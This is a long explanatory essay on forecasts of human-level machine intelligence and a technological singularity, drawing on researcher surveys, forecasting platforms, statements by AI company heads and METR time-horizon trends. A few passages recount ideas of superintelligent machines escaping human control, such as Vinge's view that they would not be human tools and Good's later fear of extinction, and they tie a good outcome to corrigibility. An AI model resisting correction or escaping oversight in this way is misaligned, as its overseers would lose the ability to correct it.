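# Will human-level machine intelligence and a technological singularity arrive in time for people alive today?

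## What it means for a singularity to arrive in time

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines more capable than people drive change faster than people can steer or foresee it. In most accounts, engineers build machines that match human ability, those machines take over the work of improving machines, progress speeds up, and the resulting machines far surpass any human mind. Such machines might cure diseases, slow ageing or make everyone much richer, so many people who find this plausible have a personal stake in whether it happens in their lifetime. That depends on whether these things are possible and when they would happen, and forecasters disagree about both.

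### The terms

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, defines human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when machines, without human help, can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to judge feasibility and ignore adoption, so a machine that could replace every surgeon would count even if no hospital bought one. The definition excludes tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

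Other definitions set the bar lower. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several, including one from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which requires machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work" without specifying which tasks qualify or how many make up "most". A machine with roughly human breadth is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the term means little unless the person using it specifies a definition. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people could easily arrive years after machines that do most professions about as well as a typical person.

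Superintelligence is a higher level than HLMI. Bostrom defines it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, a definition he and Müller repeat in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). A machine that meets the strict HLMI definition is already partway there, since it outperforms human workers at everything. People disagree about how quickly superintelligence would follow HLMI partly because they define HLMI differently.

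*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an intelligence explosion as a process in which AI-driven progress in AI squeezes years of advances into months or less. AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. The singularity is the resulting change in the rest of the world. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) used the two terms for a single chain of events, but it is useful to separate them because an explosion inside the laboratories could leave hospitals looking much the same for years. Chan and colleagues allow that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology very much, since experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time.

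The difference now matters in practice. In July 2026 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said on a podcast that the singularity was already under way, and Elon Musk posted much the same. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained* (2026), examined four such declarations by technology executives and found that each reflected a different position. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* (2026), that as far as he knew none of them had defined the word.

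Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun. Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, meant that AI is raising the pace of science until people struggle to keep up. A month earlier he had put his name to the paper by Chan and colleagues, which holds that gains from automated AI research had not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion. The two statements are compatible only because they are about different things. By Clark's definition, the singularity can arrive "in time" for somebody who dies next year without having gained anything from it. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* (2026) reports a related comparison by Bostrom, in which someone falling into a black hole crosses the point of no return without noticing anything. A person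 hoping to live longer or better needs to know when the benefits will arrive, rather than when the singularity begins.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The British statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. If a machine could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity, it could also design a better machine, since designing machines is one of those activities. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

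That proviso is important, but later writers often drop it, as James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. (Organism.earth's quotation collection, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, omits it, for example.) Good hoped that the machine would explain how to control it, and did not claim to know how himself. Barrat also recovered a 1998 biographical note in which Good took back his optimism. Good had opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine early, but he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction".

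Good expected human-level machines to be only a short step from far more intelligent ones. A contemporary had objected that there was no point in building a machine as clever as a man when people already make human brains by having children. Good replied that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary intellect, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about double the cost. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century.

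Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human brain. He based the dates mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. If the singularity failed to happen, he expected hardware progress to level off because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. He had no faith in Good's proviso, arguing that a machine with greater-than-human intelligence would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

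The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He predicted human-level machines in 2029 and the singularity, which he pictured as a merging of human and machine intelligence, in 2045. The twentieth century ended without the machine Good had expected, and the period Vinge gave for his prediction has a few years left. For people alive today, the interval between the two milestones matters as well as the dates. Kurzweil put it at sixteen years, while Vinge imagined the new era beginning a month or two after the breakthrough, or perhaps a day or two.

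### Five conditions

"In time for us" breaks down into five things that all have to happen:

1. Someone builds human-level machines.
2. An intelligence explosion follows.
3. The outcome is good, or people can still correct it.
4. The benefits reach ordinary people.
5. The person asking is alive when they do.

The third condition can come true in two ways, and the second way depends partly on corrigibility, a machine's disposition to let its makers correct, retrain or switch it off. (Good's "docile" is an early version of this idea.) The second condition is not strictly necessary for a longer life, because Chan and colleagues describe an explosion as bringing forward, by years or decades, benefits that AI might eventually deliver at its current pace. So the chance of a singularity in time, meaning the chance that all five conditions hold, is smaller than the chance of gaining something from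 AI.

The physicist Michael Nielsen showed how to put numbers on the early part of such a chain. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, reduced Vinge's story to three events. A is the building of computers of at least human intelligence within a hundred years, B is their rapidly and repeatedly raising their own intelligence, and C is a transformation that leaves the world unrecognisable. C needs B and B needs A, so

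p(C) = p(A) × p(B|A) × p(C|B),

where p(B|A) means the probability of B given that A has happened.

Nielsen asked which values a person could hold without claiming more knowledge than anybody has, rather than defending particular values. For p(A) he allowed anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Someone who says 0.01 implies a deep insight into how human thought works and why machines cannot match it, and someone who says 0.99 implies that there are no unknown obstacles. He gave p(B|A) the same range and p(C|B) a range of 0.2 to 0.9. The lowest values multiply to 0.002, or one in 500, and the highest to 0.73. With more moderate ranges (0.2 to 0.8 for the first two factors and 0.3 to 0.8 for the third), he got roughly 1 to 50 percent. To show how readily people become overconfident, he cited a 1960 experiment in which people who were completely sure they could spell a word got it right only 80 percent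 of the time.

This method works well against flat dismissal, because even Nielsen's extreme sceptic ends up with a chance too large to ignore. It is much less useful for deciding what to believe, since the top of the range is about 365 times the bottom. The method also has a downward bias that grows with the number of steps. If, out of modesty, no factor can exceed 0.9, the total can be at most 0.73 with three steps and 0.59 with five, and a sceptic could push it towards zero just by dividing the argument into more steps. Some steps may deserve 0.99 once the earlier ones have happened.

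Nielsen's figure is also for a different question from the one here. It covers the hundred years to 2111, by which time almost everyone who read his essay will be dead. His event C is also defined without regard to whether the outcome is good or bad, so human extinction would count.

### A worked example

Take a person who is 45 in 2026. Every number below is invented, and only the method matters.

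| Condition | Probability, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds human-level machines | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| An intelligence explosion follows | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| The outcome is good, or people correct it | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| The benefits reach ordinary people | 0.7 | 0.17 |
| The person is alive when they do | 0.6 | 0.10 |

In an illustrative set of 1,000 possible futures, human-level machines appear in 800. An intelligence explosion follows in 400 of those, and 240 of these turn out well or are later fixed. The benefits spread in 168, and the person is alive to enjoy them in about 100. Each factor is a share of the futures left after the previous row, so the factors multiply.

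This is also why each probability has to be conditional on the earlier ones. Suppose someone filled in the fourth row by asking how likely such benefits are in general. They might appear in 200 of the thousand futures, mostly the same ones as before plus a few that reach them in another way. Replacing 0.7 with 0.2 in the table lowers the answer from 10 percent to about 3 percent, even though nothing has become less likely, because the doubt about whether anyone builds the machines is now counted in both the first row and the fourth.

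The delays, by contrast, add up, because each starts when the previous one ends. If human-level machines come in 2045, the explosion takes another three years, and ordinary people feel the benefits twelve years after that, the date is 2060, when the person is 79. The chance of being alive depends on this date, so the last row can be filled in only once the date is known. If the second delay lasts 22 years instead of 12, the date moves to 2070 and the age to 89. If the chance of survival then drops to, say, 0.3, the total falls from 10 percent to 5, although the first four rows have not changed. Someone who is 65 today would be 99 in 2060. With a 2 percent chance of living that long, that person's total is about one in 300.

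### Why one date is not enough

The example was simplified by having the machines arrive in a single year. Serious forecasts give an arrival distribution, which is a probability for each year in which the event might happen, usually with some probability left over for "never". The median is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. It is the number that gets into headlines, but it can be badly misleading for this question.

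Keep the total of 0.8 and the combined fifteen-year delay, but spread the arrival over three possible years. The median is still 2045. For the person who is now 65, with invented chances of survival again:

| Machines arrive | Probability | Benefits reach people | Age then | Chance of being alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 0.25 | 2047 | 86 | 0.42 |
| 2045 | 0.35 | 2060 | 99 | 0.02 |
| 2070 | 0.20 | 2085 | 124 | 0 |
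| Never | 0.20 | – | – | – |

Multiplying along each row and adding the results gives 0.112. Multiplying that by the three middle conditions (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7) gives about 2.4 percent, seven times the single-date estimate. Nearly all of it comes from the early arrival, which the median doesn't show. For the 45-year-old, who has a 0.9 chance of being alive in 2047, the same calculation gives about 9 percent, compared with 10 percent from the single date. The median of a forecast can therefore be a good guide for one person and nearly useless for another.

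The average wait for a singularity can be infinite even when one is certain to arrive. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied a mathematical model of an intelligence explosion in which improvements arrive at random times. They stress that their numbers are not forecasts of AI development. In the model, if a forecaster cannot rule out feedback that is only just strong enough to cause an explosion, the chance of still waiting after t years eventually shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. The average wait is then infinite, because the sum of these chances over all future years grows without limit. An explosion is still certain in this case, and the median wait is finite. Even with every parameter known, the uncertainty stays the same size relative to the time remaining, so a forecast that is uncertain by a year when three years remain will be uncertain by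 a month when three months remain.

Actual median forecasts also change. In the survey of AI researchers, the date for a 50 percent chance of HLMI was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the survey a year before. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its dates earlier for a different milestone, the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team working without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had earlier given even odds of reaching it before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect it in 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), put the chance for that year somewhat below half and argued that a plan is bad if its success depends on whether the milestone is reached then.

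The survey asked respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Anyone who thinks a war or a long pause is likely therefore needs to lower the figures in the first row of a table like the one above before using them.

The later rows may also depend on the year. Chan and colleagues warn that an explosion would leave less time to steer away from the dangers, so an early arrival could improve a person's chance of being alive while worsening the chance that things go well. A fuller calculation therefore gives every arrival year t its own probabilities. Write a(t) for the chance that the machines arrive in year t, e(t), g(t) and b(t) for the three middle conditions given that arrival year, and S for the chance of being alive at the end of both delays, given everything before. The chance of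 a singularity in time is then the sum, over all years t, of

a(t) × e(t) × g(t) × b(t) × S(t + first delay + second delay).

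## What surveys and prediction platforms say about human-level machines

The most direct way to forecast when human-level machines will arrive is to ask people who know the field. Researchers, professional forecasters and company heads have given answers ranging from "they already exist" to 2116, and much of that spread comes from how the question is worded.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. It analysed answers from 352 people in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in October 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. The questions have hardly changed, so it is fair to compare the forecast dates. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of its questions as identical to those in the previous two surveys.

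Half of the survey's respondents get three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and say how many years it will take to reach each one. The other half get three future years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and give a probability for each. The researchers fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points to get a probability for every year, then average the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve crosses 50 percent.

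That date comes from averaging respondents' probabilities, so it may not match the typical respondent's view. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95, 45 and 10 percent. The average is 50 percent, so the survey would report 2047, although two of the three think HLMI will probably come later. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting and combining the curves both require judgement. The choice of curve matters most for distant dates. If someone gives a 20 percent chance within 50 years and no estimate for later dates, the year in which their probability reaches 50 percent comes entirely from the shape of the curve.

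The 50 percent date for HLMI moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then dropped to 2047 in the next survey, the first since ChatGPT appeared. AI Impacts had also widened its invitations from two publication venues to six. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that people from the new and old venues held similar opinions, which suggests that the wider invitations don't explain the drop.

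AI Impacts published the fourth wave, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the date for even odds of HLMI had moved again, to 2042. Respondents put HLMI 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. The latest answers were more than eighteen months old at publication, so they predate nearly all AI developments since the end of 2024.

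The format of the question also had a large effect. In 2023, respondents were randomly assigned to one of two formats. The group that named a year for each probability put even odds of HLMI 17 years away, at about 2040, and the group that named a probability for each year put them 34 years away, at about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two. Even the later date was a few years earlier than the combined forecast from 2022, so the format does not explain the shift towards earlier dates.

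*Thousands of AI Authors* also contains an indirect estimate. Respondents said what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own research area had come since they started working in it. Projecting that rate forward without any acceleration gave a median of 19 years, reasonably close to the 24 years from asking directly.

### Two questions, 69 years apart

Some respondents were instead asked when "full automation of labor" would be reached, defined in the survey as the point when unaided machines can carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. They put the chance of reaching it by 2116 at 50 percent.

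This is very hard to reconcile with 2047. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. Full automation should then be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year, yet the survey put it 69 years later. The gap was about 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had already called the two questions logically similar. For the fourth wave, which put full automation at 2098, Portfolio reports a gap of 56 years and no clear explanation for it.

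Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the gap between the 2047 and 2116 forecasts the weirdest part of the survey. He asked whether respondents really expect machines that do everything better than people, including AI research, to exist for several generations while the world stays more or less normal. Probably few of them do. AI Impacts put the two questions to different random groups (1,714 people answered one and 774 the other), so the contradiction is between groups, not within any one person's answers.

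Slow adoption can't explain the gap, since both definitions exclude it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* mentions two differences between the questions that might. One is that only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption. A rough calculation suggests that the effect of this instruction is far too small. The HLMI curve reaches 10 percent in 2027 and 50 percent in 2047. Interpolating gives about 30 percent in 2037, when the full-automation curve reaches only 10 percent. For the instruction alone to explain that difference, respondents would have to see a two-in-three chance of some catastrophe for science within fourteen years.

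The other difference is that the full-automation question followed questions about specific jobs. Respondents first estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. AI Impacts then asked them to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and to estimate when that would happen. Someone who has just answered 2100 for that occupation is unlikely to answer 2050 for all occupations. Respondents asked about "every task" weren't first prompted to think of a hard case. This seems to me the more promising explanation, but it is still a guess.

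The answers about distant milestones also change far more between surveys than the answers about near ones. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved one year earlier on average. The date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. The date for full automation moved 48 years earlier, after moving 28 years later between 2016 and 2022. Respondents seem to have fairly stable opinions about specific tasks but to improvise about full automation. The surveys are therefore good evidence that AI researchers no longer consider HLMI remote, but weak evidence for any particular year. Someone who is 45 in 2026 would be 66 at the 2023 survey's expected date for HLMI and 135 at its expected date for full automation.

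Who answers also matters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about their field. The fourth wave has a bias in the other direction. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, and about 10 percent of the recipients replied. Portfolio notes that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey draws its names. These staff see the newest systems first and have the most reason to believe in them.

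### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers, along with "superforecasters", who earned the name through accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked them about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two criteria:

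- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote to the same post instead describes this as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The two versions could easily come true in different years, because the best human is harder to beat than the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority of tasks" would allow a machine to fail at whole occupations.

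The panel forecast whether more than half of the panelists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists, rather than forecasting its arrival directly. The median expert put the chance at 80 percent. Assuming it happens, the median expert gave 2050 as the median year, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

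The 2050 date assumes that the event happens this century, which the experts gave an 80 percent chance. Their overall chance is therefore about 20 percent by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. A straight line between the last two reaches 50 percent in about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate answers. The AI Impacts date of 2047 has no such condition, so it is comparable to 2057 rather than 2050, and the two groups are closer to ten years apart than three.

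Surprisingly, the panel expects the institute's milestone later than the researchers expect HLMI, even though the milestone is easier in most respects. It leaves out physical work, lets the machine fail a tenth of the tasks in each job, and allows it to cost five times as much as a person. The 90th-percentile standard and the requirement that the system be on sale make the milestone harder, but they seem unlikely to outweigh the other differences. The two groups probably disagree about how fast AI will progress.

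Asking about agreement probably adds some delay too, since people can argue for years about whether AGI exists after a system meets the criteria. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises questions that ask panelists what their fellow panelists will say. But a commenter there points out that survey designers often use such questions to get more honest answers, because people will attribute to others a view they would be embarrassed to admit to.

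The panel separately forecast how much AI will matter by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 24 percent chance to level 9, the level of agriculture, and 11 percent to level 10, the level of the rise of humans. The combined 35 percent is well above the roughly 20 percent implied for AGI by 2039. Some experts evidently expect AI to transform society without a system that meets the AGI criteria, or before the panel agrees that one does. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the expected level rose by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters.

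The experts behind these medians disagree with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the total variation in the panel's early forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. It also reports that the vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were saying.

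### Metaculus

Metaculus is an online platform where anyone can submit a forecast and revise it at any time. Its two long-running questions on human-level machines list tests that a single system has to pass, which avoids arguments about the word "AGI."

The easier question is about the first "weakly general" system. Metaculus (2023) requires a single system to pass a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person, and to score at least 90 percent on Winograd schemas (sentences whose pronouns make sense only to a reader who understands the situation). The system must also reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and learn to explore the whole first level of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play. Metaculus also limits how much exam material the system may see in training, and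 would not count four specialised programs behind one interface.

The harder question instead requires passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio, scoring high on a broad set of exam questions and on programming problems, and having a robot assemble a complicated model car from its instructions.

On 26 July 2026, Metaculus' list of questions showed a median date of August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the general one. The second date has changed little over the past year. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median of July 2032 in August 2025, with the middle half of the probability between November 2027 and December 2041. The median was June 2033 two months later and September 2032 in March 2026. Despite a year of rapid progress, the expected wait for the general system has shortened only because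 time has passed.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money market that resolves by the same criteria, gives an expected date of 2036. The two platforms may disagree less than this suggests, because Metaculus reports a median, while Manifold's expected date is an average, which very late possibilities make later.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers advice organisation, argues that the harder definition is both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so the model car test could remain unpassed long after machines can do most office work. But none of the tests requires long independent projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The second fault is more serious for someone who hopes that machines will speed up medical research.

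The same review suggests that Metaculus may attract people who are unusually interested in AI. It cites 33 superforecasters who considered the same definition in 2022 and gave a median chance of only 25 percent that it would be met by 2048. Since the definition was the same, the difference must come from the forecasters or the date. The date accounts for a large part of it, because the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out.

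### What the heads of AI companies say

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, told WSJ Magazine in October 2026 that AGI could arrive in two to three years, in 2028 or 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) links his growing confidence to progress on agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks and use tools to do so.

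Demis Hassabis uses one of the most demanding definitions of AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes him saying at Davos in January 2026 that AGI must show all human cognitive capabilities, including the creativity to come up with a new theory of physics or a new genre of art, as well as physical skill. Hassabis called the systems of that time "nowhere near" and put AGI five to ten years away. A few months later, at Stanford, he said "2030 plus or minus a year". Marcus shares the definition, sides with the January forecast, and expects no AGI this decade.

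The midpoint of Demis Hassabis's forecast range for AGI moved from about 2033 to about 2028 between January and October, and he does not seem to have weakened his definition of AGI. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that he still requires the full range of human cognition. It also describes his "Einstein Test", which would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and check whether it can derive general relativity.

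Hassabis stands to gain if people believe his short timelines. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) lists his posts as chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, chair of DeepMind, and head of Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that raised 2.1 billion dollars this year. Short timelines help to justify such investment. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis has also acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. But he sees unreleased systems that outsiders don't, and he gave a later date in January, when his interests were much the same. His October forecast deserves some weight as a report from inside the field, but less than the same forecast from someone with nothing at stake.

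Other company heads have given earlier dates, often for easier milestones. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years. The few tasks this leaves out may be the ones that take longest. StartupCafe's *Director general Google DeepMind*, from March 2025, reports Elon Musk's claim that AGI would be available in 2026, and Sam Altman's that it could be developed in the "reasonably close" future. Of these two predictions, only Musk's is specific enough to check.

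### Is GPT-6 Astra already AGI?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, commentators argued about whether it was AGI. Part of the argument concerned ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software around the model, and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, and Marcus disputed that it is.

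However, Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced human researchers can complete in hours or days.

Those failures rule Astra out under the AI Impacts definition, since HLMI requires machines to beat people at every task. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition allows failure on a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, so neither a few unsolved debugging problems nor a perfect score on puzzles is strong evidence about whether Astra meets it. Testing that would mean comparing Astra with strong professionals in every desk job. A language model without a robot cannot meet the criteria for Metaculus's harder question, however capable it is. Hassabis gave his two-to-three-year estimate after Astra's release, so he evidently does not think it qualifies.

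A looser definition of human-level intelligence can bring the expected date much closer. From October 1 to 9, 2026, the news site Cybernews ran a small poll of 103 researchers who had published on AI or machine learning. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3 percent said that such a system already exists, 24.3 percent expected one within two years, and 19.4 percent expected one in three to five years. The median respondent was therefore early in the three-to-five-year range. Only 5.9 percent said that superintelligence exists.

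Someone who counts Astra as AGI can put the chance of human-level machines arriving at 100 percent, but that doesn't make a singularity more likely. Astra still gets stuck on research problems, so an intelligence explosion is much less certain to follow from it than from a machine that beats people at everything.

The dates below are answers to different questions. The AI Futures Project's dates come from models of AI progress and are for yet another milestone.

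| Source | What has to happen | Date asked | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | October 2023 | 2047 |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | October 2023 | 2116 |
| AI Impacts' fourth wave, via Portfolio | Every task, as above | December 2024 | 2042 |
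| AI Impacts' fourth wave, via Portfolio | Every occupation, as above | December 2024 | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most panelists agree that a system beats 90th-percentile professionals on 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every desk job, at up to five times the cost | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 (80 percent chance) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | April–May 2026 | 2047, if it happens before 2100 (80 percent chance) |
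| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes a Turing test, Winograd schemas, SAT mathematics and a video game | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, exam questions and programming problems, and assembles a model car | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Cybernews poll, via Playtech | A system does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | October 2026 | Three to five years away |
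| Hassabis, via Tom's Guide | A system has all human cognitive capabilities | October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 (one person's estimate) |

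## Forecasts built from trends and models

Forecasters can also measure what AI systems can do, estimate how fast that ability is growing, and calculate the date when it will reach a threshold that matters. This is easier to check than a survey answer, because anyone who disputes a number can replace it and redo the calculation. But the forecaster still has to choose what to measure, which growth rate to trust and where to put the threshold, and each choice can move the date by years.

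### METR's time horizon

The most influential measurement comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates each system's time horizon, the length of task the system can complete at a given success rate, which is 50 percent in the headline figures. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human.

AI systems tend to master each new benchmark within a few years, and scores on the next one can't extend the old trend line. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR got around this by combining three sets of tasks and timing skilled people to put them all on one scale. The easiest set has 66 single-step software tasks that take 1 to 30 seconds. The hardest has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

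METR then has an AI system attempt the tasks and records how often it succeeds at each. As Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, describes, METR fits a logistic curve to the results and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. If t is the time a person needs and h is the system's time horizon, the curve has the form

p(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

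Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives rounded values for several leading models:

| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. That is about seven and a half doublings, or one every 4.7 months. Based on the last two rows alone, the horizon doubled every three months.

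The doubling time therefore depends on the period. METR's original 2025 study found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. For models since 2024, METR (2026) calculated 109 days with its original tasks and 89 days with the larger set it introduced in January, Time Horizon 1.1. METR thinks the two figures differ because the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The AI Futures Project uses slower rates. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of the current doubling time as 4 months and Eli Lifland's as 4.5, both down from 5.5.

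Estimating a trend over a long period uses more data, but some of it comes from years when companies built AI quite differently. A trend from a short, recent period could reflect a temporary burst. Nobody has a decisive argument for either period, so it makes sense to calculate the forecast with both.

### From twelve hours to a working year

Start from Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours in February 2026. A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the target divided by the starting value:

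- For a month, log₂(167/12) = 3.8 doublings.
- For a year, log₂(2,000/12) = 7.4 doublings.

Multiplying by the doubling time gives the wait.

| Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 7 months | May 2028 | June 2030 |

The starting value is also very uncertain. Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. With four-month doublings, the time horizon reaches a working year at the end of 2028 if it starts at 5 hours, and in October 2027 if it starts at 66. Those dates are about fifteen months apart, while switching between the two doubling times moves the date by nearly two years.

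The calculation also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. It could shrink, since someone who can plan and recover from mistakes over a month may need few new skills to work for a year. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a working year around December 2027. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 4/0.1 = 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in the middle of 2029. An infinite horizon means only that the system could handle a task of any length as well as a person could. People disagree strongly about how much the doubling time will shrink, and a few months of data can't settle the question.

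METR's time-horizon tasks are mostly software work, while HLMI covers every kind of task, so even a time horizon of a working year would not amount to HLMI. Second Thoughts argues that the original study contains very little about when machines could replace most workers, though some readers took it as confirmation that this was five years away.

### Reliability, ceilings and cheating

A 50 percent success rate is far below what most employers would accept. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon is 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 percent success, but only 27 minutes at 80 percent. Putting both values into the formula above gives b = 0.58, and on that curve success reaches 90 percent only for tasks of about seven minutes.

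Low reliability matters less when results are easy to check. If a system succeeds half the time and its failures are independent, four attempts have a 94 percent chance of including at least one success, which an automatic test can identify. But failures are often not independent, because a system that misunderstands a task will probably misunderstand it again. Many kinds of work also have no automatic test.

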